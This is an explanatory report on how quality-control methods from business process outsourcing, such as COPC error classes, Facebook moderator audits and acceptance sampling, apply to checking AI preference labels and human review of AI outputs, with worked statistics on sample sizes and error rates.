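# What outsourcing quality control can teach preference labelling and human oversight of AI

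## How outsourced work and AI preference labels are checked

Business process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another firm to run a routine operation, such as answering customers' calls, moderating posts on a social network or processing insurance claims. The buyer is called the client, and the firm that does the work is called the vendor. Much of the work is judgement. A call handler decides whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and a moderator decides whether a post counts as hate speech. Nobody can watch every decision, so clients and vendors have routines for checking some of them and drawing conclusions about the rest.

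Companies that develop artificial intelligence also pay people to read two answers from a language model and pick the better one, then train later models on those choices. They and their customers employ people to review what a model has written or is about to do. Both jobs resemble outsourced work closely enough that the quality-control routines used in outsourcing might transfer. Whether they do depends on how consistent the labels become and how many bad items the reviewers catch.

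### Inside an outsourced operation

Call handlers and moderators work in teams, each with a leader who coaches the members and checks some of their work. Auditors, usually called quality analysts in the industry, score finished work against a form. The contract between client and vendor typically sets targets for speed and accuracy, and the auditors' scores are used to measure accuracy. In a survey by COPC, a firm that certifies contact centres (*Contact Center Quality Assurance*, 2022), 52% of executives said an independent quality team and the team leaders shared the checking. Another 32% left it to an internal quality team, and 14% to team leaders alone.

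Content moderation follows much the same plan. In 2018 Facebook had about 7,500 moderators, a mix of its own employees, contractors and staff of partner firms, according to *Hard Questions*, a post by Silver, the company's vice-president of operations. New moderators spent at least 80 hours with a live instructor, then practised on a replica of the real system. Auditors checked a sample of moderators' decisions every week, and the company also audited the auditors. Ideally, Silver wrote, any two moderators would make the same decision about the same content, but she acknowledged that judgements vary where the rules are not precise enough. She did not report how often the audits found a wrong decision.

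COPC's standard is a good example of how the industry writes such arrangements down. Senior managers from several large organisations drew it up in 1996, and the committee they founded still meets twice a year, according to *COPC Inc. Announces the New COPC Customer Experience (CX) Standard, Release 8.0* (Colvin, 2026). COPC publishes an edition for BPO firms and in-house contact centres, and will move organisations that already hold its certificate to Release 8.0 in January 2027. COPC makes its money from training and certification, so its claims about how the standard affects profits need outside support, but its definitions are useful even without that support.

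The standard sorts serious mistakes by what they harm. COPC's *Customer Critical Error* covers significant mistakes that substantially harm the customer's experience. COPC's *Business Critical Error* covers unnecessary cost or lost revenue, and for an outsourcing vendor "the business" can mean the client. Compliance-critical errors break a law, regulation or policy, and COPC's *Compliance Critical Error* gives examples such as disclosing private data and giving customers false information. Suppose a customer calls about a double charge. A call handler who reads out the account details without checking the caller's identity makes a compliance-critical error. Refunding the charge twice is a business-critical error, and ending the call without correcting the charge is a customer-critical error.

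COPC's *High Performance Management Techniques Student Manual* (2024) describes a method in which a single critical error fails the whole call, but a non-critical error does not. Accuracy for each class of critical error is the share of checked calls with no error of that class. If auditors check 200 calls and find customer-critical errors in 10, customer-critical accuracy is 95%, however many errors those 10 calls contained. COPC's *What are the guidelines for QA form design and attributes* advises reporting each class separately because the consequences differ. A single average could hide a run of privacy breaches if thousands of other calls were handled well.

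The manual's quiz for managers gives benchmarks of 95% for customer-critical accuracy, 95% for business-critical accuracy and 98% for compliance-critical accuracy. At the customer-critical benchmark, one call in twenty still goes seriously wrong for the customer. COPC's *Contact Center Glossary* defines benchmark data as the best performance its staff have seen in audits and reviews, so these figures describe a very good operation. The mean accuracies COPC published in 2022 from its certification programmes ranged from 86% to 98%, depending on the class of accuracy.

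COPC's manual also separates two uses of checking that managers easily confuse. The first is to measure the quality of the whole operation, mainly to find policies and procedures that hinder customers. Auditors do this with an unbiased sample of calls. The second is to coach the individuals who took the calls, and for this team leaders draw their own sample, weighted towards risk. That sample will have a higher rate of problems than the operation as a whole, so coaching scores are a poor estimate of a vendor's accuracy.

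COPC's method calls for verifying workers' skills before hiring, before their first live work, whenever procedures or systems change, and at least once a year after that. According to COPC's *Key Updates at a glance*, Release 8.0 extends the training and verification rules to AI systems that serve customers. Release 8.0 also requires an operation to take any person or system that makes frequent errors off the work until the cause is resolved.

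### From two answers to a reward model

Take a person who asks a chatbot why bread goes stale. The developer has the model write two answers, and an annotator, a person who labels data for training or testing models, reads both and picks the second. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write the resulting record as (x, y₁, y₂, z): the prompt, the two answers, and a label z that is 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if the second is. Here z = 0. A large collection of such records, known as preference data, goes into training a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score r(x, y). A common method adjusts the scores until the gap between them predicts the annotators' choices:

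P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Annotators should be equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and should prefer an answer that leads by one point about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model scores the new answers during that training, so no annotator needs to look at them.

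Real labels often carry more information than a 0 or a 1. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, scored each pair of answers from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), with no zero. They could also mark a pair as having no valid answer, and they had to justify their choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people labelled each pair independently. The team dropped any pair that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, and otherwise took their average, rounded to a whole number. So if five annotators gave 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the final label would be 2, and it would not show that two people had preferred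 the first answer.

NVIDIA bought these labels through Scale AI and Translated, vendors that recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The choice of vendor may have affected the labels. In Scale AI's three subsets, most labels cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while in Translated's multilingual subset they cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or otherwise, to state firmer preferences, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The coding prompts came from the same archive as the multilingual ones but still received firmer labels, which somewhat supports the first explanation, although two pieces of code may also differ more plainly in quality than two pieces of prose.

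Older outsourcing firms have entered this market too. Concentrix's listed services include preference ranking, evaluation of model responses and human review of AI-assisted workflows, along with calibration and audit sampling. Firstsource's *Frontier AI lab scales RLHF preference evaluation* describes how its staff compared pairs of answers for an unnamed AI developer, rating them both overall and for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness.

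A developer that pays people to label answers can also test them. Some chatbots show ordinary users two answers and ask which they like, which gives the developer labels almost free. But Cai and Li point out that the developer cannot plant questions with known answers among the users' own, or require anyone to judge the same pair twice. They propose drawing the two answers from different models and checking how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. If people in general prefer that answer 70% of the time, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability ½ + η(0.7 − ½), which is 70% for a fully attentive user (η = 1) and 50% for one who clicks at random (η = 0). The developer should leave out the labels of users whose rate stays near 50% over many choices. In its simplest form, the method assumes that everybody's questions favour the stronger model equally, so a careful user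 with unusual questions or tastes could look careless.

### Reviewing what models do

In the second kind of AI work, a reviewer examines a model's output, or an action it proposes, and can stop or correct it. The item might be a drafted reply to a customer, a change to a program, or a payment that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is about to make. Annotators sometimes make the same judgements. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), annotators saw pairs of messages and other actions that an AI agent might take on a user's behalf. They marked whether each one leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed, then chose the better of the two. A reviewer who overlooks a leak just before a message is sent lets the information out, while an annotator who makes the same mistake adds one bad label to a collection of thousands,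 where other labels may outweigh it.

The two jobs therefore need different measures. For example, an AI agent might draft 100 messages, 10 of which leak private information. If a reviewer flags 6 of the leaking messages and 9 of the harmless ones, the catch rate (the share of bad items flagged) is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the false alarm rate (the share of good items flagged) is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The reviewer's overall accuracy is 87%, which is lower than the 90% they would score by approving every message and catching no leaks.

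If a second reviewer checks the same 100 messages and makes the same decision on 96 of them, reliability looks high. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgements of an item agree. Validity, the extent to which a judgement captures what it is supposed to capture, can still be poor. If the guidelines cover medical details and home addresses but not salaries, the two reviewers may agree while both missing every salary.

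Contact centres have a version of this problem. COPC describes a call in which the handler correctly tells a customer that an item does not qualify for free repair. Auditors normally pass such a call because the handler followed the process and answered accurately. Any number of auditors could agree on the pass, even though the customer still has a broken item. COPC's 2022 survey similarly found that organisations tend to give higher figures for problems solved at first contact than their customers do. Some organisations count a problem as solved if the customer does not ring back within 24 hours.

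### The checks that developers report

Recent datasets mostly start with a test or practice round for annotators. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a video benchmark, each annotator completed 30 practice items, and the team reviewed wrong or ambiguous answers with them before the main work. *UniSRM* (2026), on speech, required annotators to pass a short test containing known-answer items, whose answers the team had fixed in advance. Tamber and colleagues, who recruited through the online platform Prolific, gave each annotator guidelines and one practice example. HelpSteer3 required a relevant degree for science questions, software work experience for coding questions, and fluency for tasks in other languages.

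*HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a model that scores images by human preference, required its annotators to get at least 16 of 20 pairs right. The pairs came from a set of 600 that professional artists had judged. Somebody tossing a coin would pass about 6 times in 1,000. But an annotator who matched the reference choice 80% of the time, the rate at which the artists themselves converged, would still fail about 37% of the time. The test can therefore screen out people who guess, but 20 pairs are rather few for ranking annotators who try.

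The most contract-like arrangement appears in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a preference dataset with about 3,600 annotators in five countries. Everybody first completed ten training tasks. Of the tasks in this phase, 9.4% were attention tests, in which only one answer was related to the prompt and the others might be about a cruise or a recipe. Anyone who failed two of these tests was removed. Each queue of 500 annotators from one country and language could start the real work only when its members had passed at least 85% of the attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of their written reasons as medium or high quality. The team removed more than 350 people over the whole project. Attention tests catch people who are not reading, but they don't measure how well those people would choose between two competent essays.

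Once work begins, the most common safeguard is to have several people label the same item. Teams handle disagreement differently, and how they handle it matters more than the number of labels. *UniSRM* kept a pair for its reinforcement-learning and test sets only if two of three annotators agreed and their choice matched a label that Google's Gemini model had already produced. This removes noise, but it also removes every pair on which the majority of annotators disagreed with Gemini, where human judgement had most to add. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three doctoral students label every item, and discarded 23% of items for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences. *HPSv3* collected 9 to 19 judgements per pair and trained its model only on pairs where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%. Tamber and colleagues instead asked for more labels when there was no clear majority.

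Discarding disputed items makes the remaining labels look more reliable, and Wang and colleagues give it as one reason for the high agreement they report. A contact centre cannot discard the calls its auditors find hard to score, because those calls still affected customers and an accuracy figure that excluded them would not describe all the centre's work.

Audits of finished labels cover anything from a sample to every label. The *MultiWorldBench* team inspected a random 20% of each batch and, if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, had a different annotator redo the whole batch. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the vendor, Scale AI, ran automated checks, had at least two people review each annotation, and removed the work of annotators it considered untrustworthy or who rarely agreed with others. Tamber and colleagues had a language model read all the written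 explanations and flag weak ones. They then manually reviewed the work of annotators with many flags and, where they confirmed poor quality, deleted all of that annotator's work.

Contact centres have also moved from sampling towards full review. Most quality teams could once review only 2% to 5% of interactions, according to the consultants McNair and Webber in *Did the Agent Follow the Policy* (2026). They report in *AI Quality Monitoring in Contact Centers* (2026) that most large centres now regularly use software to score every call, but that customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved often look much as they did under sampling.

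An auditor can see whether a written reason is specific and whether the annotator pasted it from somewhere, but a fluent reason can accompany a bad choice. Auditing reasons can also exclude some annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a dataset meant to widen the range of people whose preferences count. The vendor's managers needed to read the explanations from every country, so annotators in France, Italy, Brazil and India had to write theirs in English, and the vendor screened for some command of it. The resulting preferences may not represent people who speak no English.

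These accounts come from teams that chose to publish their data. Much less is public about the labels behind large commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's early Gemini reports gave only general assurances about the training and screening of labellers, such as a statement that data collection met the company's own best practices.

The table matches the main outsourcing methods with their closest counterparts in these datasets. The matches are loosest for calibration and drift, because the datasets' documentation covers initial tests more fully than later meetings or retests.

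| Method | In outsourced operations | Nearest counterpart in AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | Auditors score an unbiased sample of calls to measure the whole operation | *MultiWorldBench*: inspection of 20% of each batch |
| Agreement measure | Auditors score the same call independently and compare results | Wang and colleagues: three to five independent labels per pair |
| Calibration session | Auditors compare their scores with an expert's, at least quarterly under Release 7.0 of the COPC standard | *MultiWorldBench*: discussion of wrong or ambiguous practice answers with annotators |
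| Drift tracking | Managers verify skills again after changes and at least once a year | *UniSRM*: exclusion of annotators who keep failing known-answer items |
| Repeat inspection | Facebook audited its auditors, according to Silver | *HelpSteer2*: at least two human reviews of each annotation |
| Automated scoring | Software scores every call | Tamber and colleagues: a language model reads every explanation |
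| Accuracy target | COPC benchmarks of 95% or 98%, by class of error | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*: 85% pass mark for each queue of 500 annotators |

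## Audit samples: how many items to check and what the result shows

An auditor who checks 100 labels and finds 5 wrong knows the error rate of those 100, but the client wants to know the error rate of the thousands that nobody checked. How well the sample estimates that rate depends mostly on how many labels the auditor checked and how the auditor picked them, and dataset teams often choose both out of habit.

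*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned human annotation or validation. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation gave an error rate for the finished labels. The mean reported rate was 8.3% and the median was 6%. Most rates came from a sample, with a median size of 200 items, and no team gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Many teams picked a round number such as 100 or 200, or a flat 5% of the data. The survey covered leading conferences and fairly popular datasets, so practice elsewhere is probably worse.

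### From a sample to an error rate

If 5 of 100 randomly drawn labels are wrong, the best single guess for a very large batch is an error rate of 5%, but another draw could easily have contained 2 errors or 9. A confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, sets each end of the range separately. Write X for the number of errors in a sample and k for the number the auditor found. For a 95% interval, the lower end θ_L and the upper end θ_U satisfy:

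P(X ≥ k; θ_L) = 0.025

P(X ≤ k; θ_U) = 0.025

If an audit finds k errors, the lower end of the interval is the true error rate at which a sample of that size would contain k or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would contain k or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 5 errors in 100, the interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. If auditors repeated the audit with many fresh samples, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

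Many textbooks teach a shortcut for the confidence interval, which is the observed error rate plus or minus about two standard errors. The shortcut fails when errors are rare. With no errors in 55 items, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the work is certain to be perfect, while the exact interval runs up to 6.5%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends exact intervals for this reason. It also uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite batch without putting items back. This matters when auditors check a large part of a batch, because each item they check leaves fewer unknown.

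For a batch of 1,000 labels with a true error rate of 5%, they put the margin of error at about 4 percentage points with 100 items checked and 2.75 with 200. If the true rate is 10%, the margins are 5.5 and 3.75 points. The typical audit in the earlier survey could therefore barely distinguish a dataset with 3% errors from one with 7%. The survey recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. At a true error rate of 5%, checking 456 items gives a margin of about 2 points.

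A simpler formula is good enough for planning. For an expected accuracy or error rate p, a margin m and 95% confidence, the sample size for a very large dataset is n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m². For a dataset of N items, it falls to n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N). *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which used a language model to classify uses of the English verb "consider", recommends a margin of 1 percentage point. At 96% accuracy, that requires checking about 1,476 items from a very large dataset, or 1,286 from a dataset of 10,000. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of items to check. Once a dataset is large, its size hardly affects that number.

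Some recent teams do justify their sample sizes. *IncompeBench* (2026), a test of music search, had people review 385 of the relevance labels that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had assigned to songs. The formula gives 385 for a margin of error of 5 percentage points in the worst case, where half the labels are wrong (p = 0.5). If 5% were wrong, a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2 points.

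Even a large enough sample gives a reliable error rate only if the check is competent. The survey describes TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and other things named in text. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but a later team that checked all the labels put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this to argue for larger samples, but sample size does not explain the gap. Twenty errors in 300 give an interval of about 4% to 10%, and a random sample of 300 from a dataset with 23.9% errors would almost never contain so few. The two teams must have drawn their items differently, applied different standards or differed in how many errors they noticed. A larger sample does not reduce the effect of auditors' own mistakes, which a later section covers.

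### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

A client receiving 1,000 labels needs to decide whether to accept them or send them back, and may not need to know their exact error rate to do so. Acceptance sampling lets the client decide by checking a sample. The US military once used it to judge equipment on delivery. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues believe they were the first to study it for data annotation.

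In the simplest version, an auditor checks n randomly drawn items and accepts the batch if at most c are wrong. To choose n and c, the client and vendor first settle four numbers. The acceptable error rate, p_a, is one the client is content with, and the unacceptable error rate, p_r, is one it wants to keep out. The producer's risk, α, is the chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate is p_a, which hurts the vendor. The consumer's risk, β, is the chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is p_r, which hurts the client. A plan has to satisfy two inequalities:

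P(X ≤ c; p_a, n) ≥ 1 − α

P(X ≤ c; p_r, n) ≤ β

Statisticians call the range between p_a and p_r the indifference zone, and the plan gives no guarantees within it. The search for a plan starts at c = 0. One finds the largest sample size that still protects the vendor and the smallest that protects the client. If the smallest is no bigger than the largest, one uses the smallest. Otherwise, one raises c by one and tries again. Software does this quickly. Klie and colleagues published a Python package, and Truong's *AccSamplingDesign* describes one for R.

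The 2024 paper gives sampling plans for batches of 1,000 under two sets of requirements. For the strict set (p_a = 1%, p_r = 3%, α = 1%, β = 10%), the plan is to check 428 items and allow at most 8 errors. For the relaxed set (p_a = 2%, p_r = 5%, α = 5%, β = 20%), it is to check 425 items and allow at most 8 errors. The relaxed plan can't be right, because it would reject about half of all batches with 2% errors, when the vendor's risk was supposed to be 5%. The 425 is probably 245 with two digits swapped, since checking 245 items and allowing at most 8 errors would meet the relaxed requirements, accepting 96.5% of batches with 2% errors and 9.9% of those with 5%.

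Even 428 and 245 are larger than the settings demand, because they hold the client's risk to about half the stated level. The smallest plans that meet the settings are 360 items with at most 7 errors (strict) and 175 items with at most 6 errors (relaxed). The smaller plan treats batches of 1,000 as follows:

| True error rate of the batch | Chance that the plan accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% |
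| 2% | 95% |
| 3% | 74% |
| 4% | 43% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 8% | under 1% |

These figures, when plotted, form the plan's operating characteristic curve. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, calls the curve the primary tool for investigating a plan.

Checking a fixed percentage of each batch is common, but it protects small batches much less than large ones, because protection depends on the number of items checked and hardly at all on the percentage. Under the *MultiWorldBench* rule, an auditor inspects 20% of each batch and passes it if no more than 10% of the inspected labels are wrong. Suppose 15% of a batch's labels are wrong. If the batch has 100 labels, the auditor checks 20, and the batch passes about 38% of the time. If it has 1,000 labels, the auditor checks 200, and the batch passes less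 than 2% of the time.

Other plans let the auditor stop early when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad. In a double plan, the auditor takes a first sample and draws a second only if the result is unclear. The paper's double plan for the relaxed settings starts with 144 items. The auditor accepts the batch if the sample contains up to 3 errors and rejects it if there are 10 or more. If there are 4 to 9, the auditor checks another 144 items and accepts the batch if the two samples together contain no more than 9 errors. When 2% of labels are wrong, this plan needs about 190 items on average, compared with 245 for a single plan of similar strength. When 5% are wrong, it needs about 256, because the first sample is usually inconclusive. Auditors can reduce that number by stopping as soon as they find the tenth error.

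A sequential plan extends the idea to every item: after each one, the auditor accepts, rejects or continues, using limits that depend on the errors found so far. Checking could go on for a very long time if the true error rate is in the indifference zone, so the paper recommends stopping at the single plan's sample size and applying that plan's limit. With such a cap, sequential plans needed about half as many items as confidence intervals did.

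Klie and colleagues then simulated 1,000 audits of two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL-2003 marks names in news text, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences (6.4%) contained an error. IMDB labels the sentiment of film reviews, and 499 of its 24,799 labels (2.0%) were wrong. The table gives the number of items checked, which is an average for the sequential plans. The sample size for an interval depends on whether the planner assumes p_a or p_r as the likely error rate.

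| Dataset and settings | Single plan | Capped sequential plan | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, strict | 585 | 92 | 803 or 1,389 |
| CoNLL-2003, relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288 or 443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 462 | 992 or 1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260 or 501 |

The plans rejected CoNLL-2003 almost every time. The strict plans gave mixed results on IMDB, as expected, because its 2% error rate lies between their limits of 1% and 3%. The relaxed plans mostly accepted IMDB, except for sequential sampling without a cap, which also needed 620 items on average. The plans reduced the number of items to check most for CoNLL-2003, whose error rate was well above both limits. For IMDB under the relaxed settings, a single plan could require checking more items than estimating an interval would.

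According to the paper, acceptance sampling gives the same statistical guarantees as estimating the error rate, but requires checking fewer items. This slightly overstates the case, because acceptance sampling only determines whether to accept the work, while a confidence interval shows the client how bad the work is. A client that wants to track a vendor's accuracy from month to month still needs the estimate.

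The authors also caution that their calculations assume independent errors, which matters mainly for how auditors draw the sample. If auditors pick single labels at random, the calculation holds for that batch even when one careless annotator made all the mistakes. It does not hold if they pick whole images or documents and count every label inside as a separate draw, because errors tend to cluster within the same image. The authors advise treating the whole image or sentence as the item.

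### The chance that an accepted batch is good

β is the chance that a bad batch passes the audit, not the chance that an accepted batch is bad. Klie and colleagues confuse the two kinds of probability when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below p_a "with a chance of β". To work out how likely an accepted batch is to be bad, the client also needs to know how often the vendor delivers bad batches.

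Suppose a client uses the plan of 175 items and 6 errors to audit two vendors, each of which delivers 1,000 batches. Every batch has either 2% errors (good) or 5% (bad). The careful vendor delivers 900 good batches and 100 bad ones. About 859 of the good and 20 of the bad pass, so 98% of the accepted batches are good. The careless vendor delivers 100 good batches and 900 bad ones. About 95 of the good and 178 of the bad pass, so only 35% of the accepted batches are good. Even if a vendor delivered only bad batches, about a fifth would pass. Records of past audits are worth keeping because they let the client estimate which kind of vendor it has.

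The team can make a firmer promise if somebody checks every item in each rejected batch and corrects all the errors. NIST gives the resulting average error rate as P × p × (N − n)/N, where p is the error rate of incoming batches and P is the chance that the plan accepts one. With the same plan and batches of 1,000, this average never rises above about 1.8%, whatever the vendor delivers. It is highest when incoming batches have around 3% errors, since most of those pass. At 5%, the outgoing rate is only 0.8%, but the team checks an average of 837 of every 1,000 items.

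### Fifty-five decisions a week

Facebook's audits of its moderators are a good example to apply this arithmetic to, because people's jobs depended on the result. Newton (2019), in *The Trauma Floor*, interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a vendor that moderated posts for Facebook in Phoenix. One moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random. A Cognizant auditor judged those posts again, and Facebook's own staff then audited some of the auditor's decisions. Miguel's accuracy score was the share of his sampled decisions judged correct after this process. If he rightly removed a post but chose the wrong reason, that also counted as an error.

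The target was 95%, and moderators who fell below it risked losing their jobs. Newton reports that the site as a whole never met the target for long. It usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92% when the article appeared.

With 55 decisions audited, 2 errors give a score of 96.4% and 3 give 94.5%, so a moderator can make at most 2 errors and still meet the target. The binomial distribution implies that a moderator who is truly 95% accurate falls below the target in about 52% of weeks. One who is 90% accurate makes twice as many mistakes but still passes in about 8% of weeks. To pass nine weeks in ten, a moderator needs a true accuracy of about 98%. In a team of 100 people who were each 95% accurate, about half would miss the target every week, and who missed it would change from week to week.

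Auditing one more decision can also change a moderator's chance of failing considerably, which nobody could have intended. With 59 decisions, a moderator can make only 2 errors and still pass, so one who is 95% accurate fails 57% of the time. With 60, 3 errors give a score of exactly 95%, which passes, and the same moderator fails 35% of the time.

Facebook's rule is close to a textbook acceptance plan. Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for statistical software, describes a plan that checks 52 items and allows at most 2 errors. The plan has about a 5% chance of rejecting a batch with 1.5% errors (the producer's risk) and about a 10% chance of accepting one with 10% errors (the consumer's risk). A moderator with 5% errors falls well between those two rates, in the plan's indifference zone, where the chances of passing and failing are close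 to even. Moving the pass mark doesn't solve the problem, because if Facebook allowed 5 errors in 55, a 95% accurate moderator would pass about 94% of the time, but a 90% accurate one would still pass more than half the time. Telling the two apart with the risks in Minitab's example takes roughly 230 decisions, or about four weeks of audits.

The same audits were much better at measuring the site. Newton puts the Phoenix workforce at about 1,000 moderators. If each had 55 decisions audited a week, the total of 55,000 would be enough to estimate the site's score to within about 0.2 points. Chance therefore can't explain a site score of 92%. The score could still be misleading, because it measured agreement with the auditors. Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both let through an obvious sale of heroin, the system counted the decision as correct. Moderators could also appeal against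 errors, and a later section covers how these disputes affect scores. The audits could do little to stop bad decisions, since they left more than 96% of all decisions unchecked.

### Which items to draw

COPC takes a similar view of individual scores in contact centres. In its manual for managers, it warns team leaders against scoring one person on a handful of calls and sets the minimum at about 250 evaluations. If 5% of calls contain an error, a sample of 250 gives a margin of error of just under 3 percentage points. A team leader who checks four of a person's calls a month would need more than five years to reach 250. COPC would rather have team leaders discuss particular calls with the person who took them, which doesn't require a score.

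The manual also advises against the common practice of checking the same number of calls for every person and averaging the results. If one call handler takes 900 calls a month and gets 98% right, and another takes 100 and gets 80% right, together they get 96.2% right. An auditor who checks 20 calls from each would expect a score of 89%, because the second handler supplies a tenth of the calls but half the sample. COPC warns that choosing calls by type or length also skews the score. It prefers remote listening for measuring the operation, since people may handle calls differently with somebody sitting next to them.

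An auditor who knows how many calls each person took can easily remove the bias from fixed quotas by weighting, so COPC goes too far, for fixed quotas, in saying that biased results of this kind are worthless for deciding what to do. *ES-Trace* (2026) used weighting in a different setting. It used a language model to score what developers of code-writing models disclose about where their data comes from, and people checked 230 of the scores. The team sampled some groups of documents more heavily than others, then weighted each checked score by the inverse of its group's sampling fraction. If auditors check one call in 5 from one group and one in 50 from another, each checked call counts as 5 calls in the first group and 50 in the second.

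Stratified sampling, which draws separately from each group, is the right choice when the client needs a figure for every group or when an important group is small. If 2% of a vendor's work is in Hindi and the rest is in English, a random sample of 300 items will contain about 6 in Hindi, too few to give a useful error rate. The auditor can take 150 from each language instead. If 3 of the English items and 15 of the Hindi ones are wrong, the error rates are 2% and 10%. Weighted by each language's share of the work, the overall rate is about 2.2%, which the plain average of 6% would greatly overstate. *IncompeBench* stratified its 385 items by relevance label and query style and reported precision for each label. The most common mistake was labelling irrelevant songs slightly relevant. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* recommends drawing from every batch if a dataset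 has no natural groups.

Risk-based samples concentrate on the items most likely to contain errors. COPC recommends them for coaching, and suggests separate "focused" samples for current problems, such as a new refund rule that call handlers keep getting wrong. Neither type can measure overall accuracy unless the auditor knows every item's chance of selection and weights the results to account for it.

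*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a language model to help prepare reference answers about clinical trials, and experts reviewed two separate samples of them, one risk-based and one random. They confirmed 35 of the 40 answers for which the model's confidence was lowest, and all 24 answers chosen at random from the rest. The team concluded that its method was about as accurate as having two people annotate everything independently. The design is sound, but the random sample is too small to support that conclusion, because 24 correct answers out of 24 are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

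### Sampling only the posts that came down

Meta now publishes a measure called precision, which uses sampling differently from the Phoenix audits. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines it as the share of posts the company acted against that really broke its rules. Staff relabel a sample of the posts acted against. Two people may judge the same post, with a third to break ties. Meta then reports a 95% confidence range, for example 98% to 99%. (The page's example says that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 posts were "incorrectly identified", which must be an error for "correctly identified".) The measure covers most enforcement on Facebook and Instagram so far.

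Publishing a range is better than publishing only a score. But the sample contains only posts that Meta acted against, so it can't be used to estimate how many posts that broke the rules stayed up. Suppose users publish 10,000 posts that break the rules, and Meta removes 1,000 posts, of which 980 broke them. Precision is 98%, but the catch rate is under 10%. The Phoenix audits sampled from all of a moderator's decisions, including those to leave a post up, so they could at least find missed violations among the posts that moderators had seen.

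Precision also differs from the false alarm rate. In the earlier example of 100 messages from an AI agent, the false alarm rate was 10%, but precision was only 40%, since 6 of the 15 flagged messages were leaks. Precision was low because harmless messages were much more common than leaks.

Checks of AI-written labels can have the same blind spot. *LLM_annotate* (2026), a tool that uses a language model to label what fictional characters do and what their actions suggest about them, has a person review 100 random labels by default. In its example, the reviewer found 95% of the labels correct, and the tool reported an interval of 89% to 98%. Its documentation warns that this check doesn't cover relevant actions the model didn't label. Finding those requires sampling passages from the text, including passages where the model labelled nothing.

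### When there is no right answer to check against

All these calculations assume that an auditor can tell a wrong item from a right one, which is often impossible with preference labels. For example, if 70% of people prefer the second of two answers about stale bread, an annotator who picks the first may still have read both carefully.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out what an expert audit can achieve under these conditions. They suppose that an annotator judges a fraction η of the pairs attentively and picks at random on the rest. The company wants to distinguish an annotator who meets a target, such as η = 95%, from one at or below a penalty threshold, such as η = 80%. They prove that for any test, the two error probabilities must add up to at least ½ × exp(−nD), where n is the number of audited pairs and D measures how different the two kinds of annotator's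 labels look. When most pairs are close calls, D is tiny, because careful people disagree with one another almost as often as they disagree with random picks.

On three of four preference datasets, bringing this minimum down to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 audited pairs per annotator. Far fewer were enough on the fourth, where one answer was usually the clear favourite. Liu and colleagues consider an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week and conclude that auditing a few hundred of them each week is infeasible. A company that could pay experts to audit that many pairs could have them do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts' labels.

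These numbers are optimistic because they are for a test that uses exact information about how the population would split on each pair. In practice, an expert auditor gives a second opinion and counts how often the annotator agrees with it. Liu and colleagues show that the chance of agreement is ½(1 + cη), where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½) over the pairs, p is the chance that an attentive annotator prefers the first answer, and q is the chance that the expert does.

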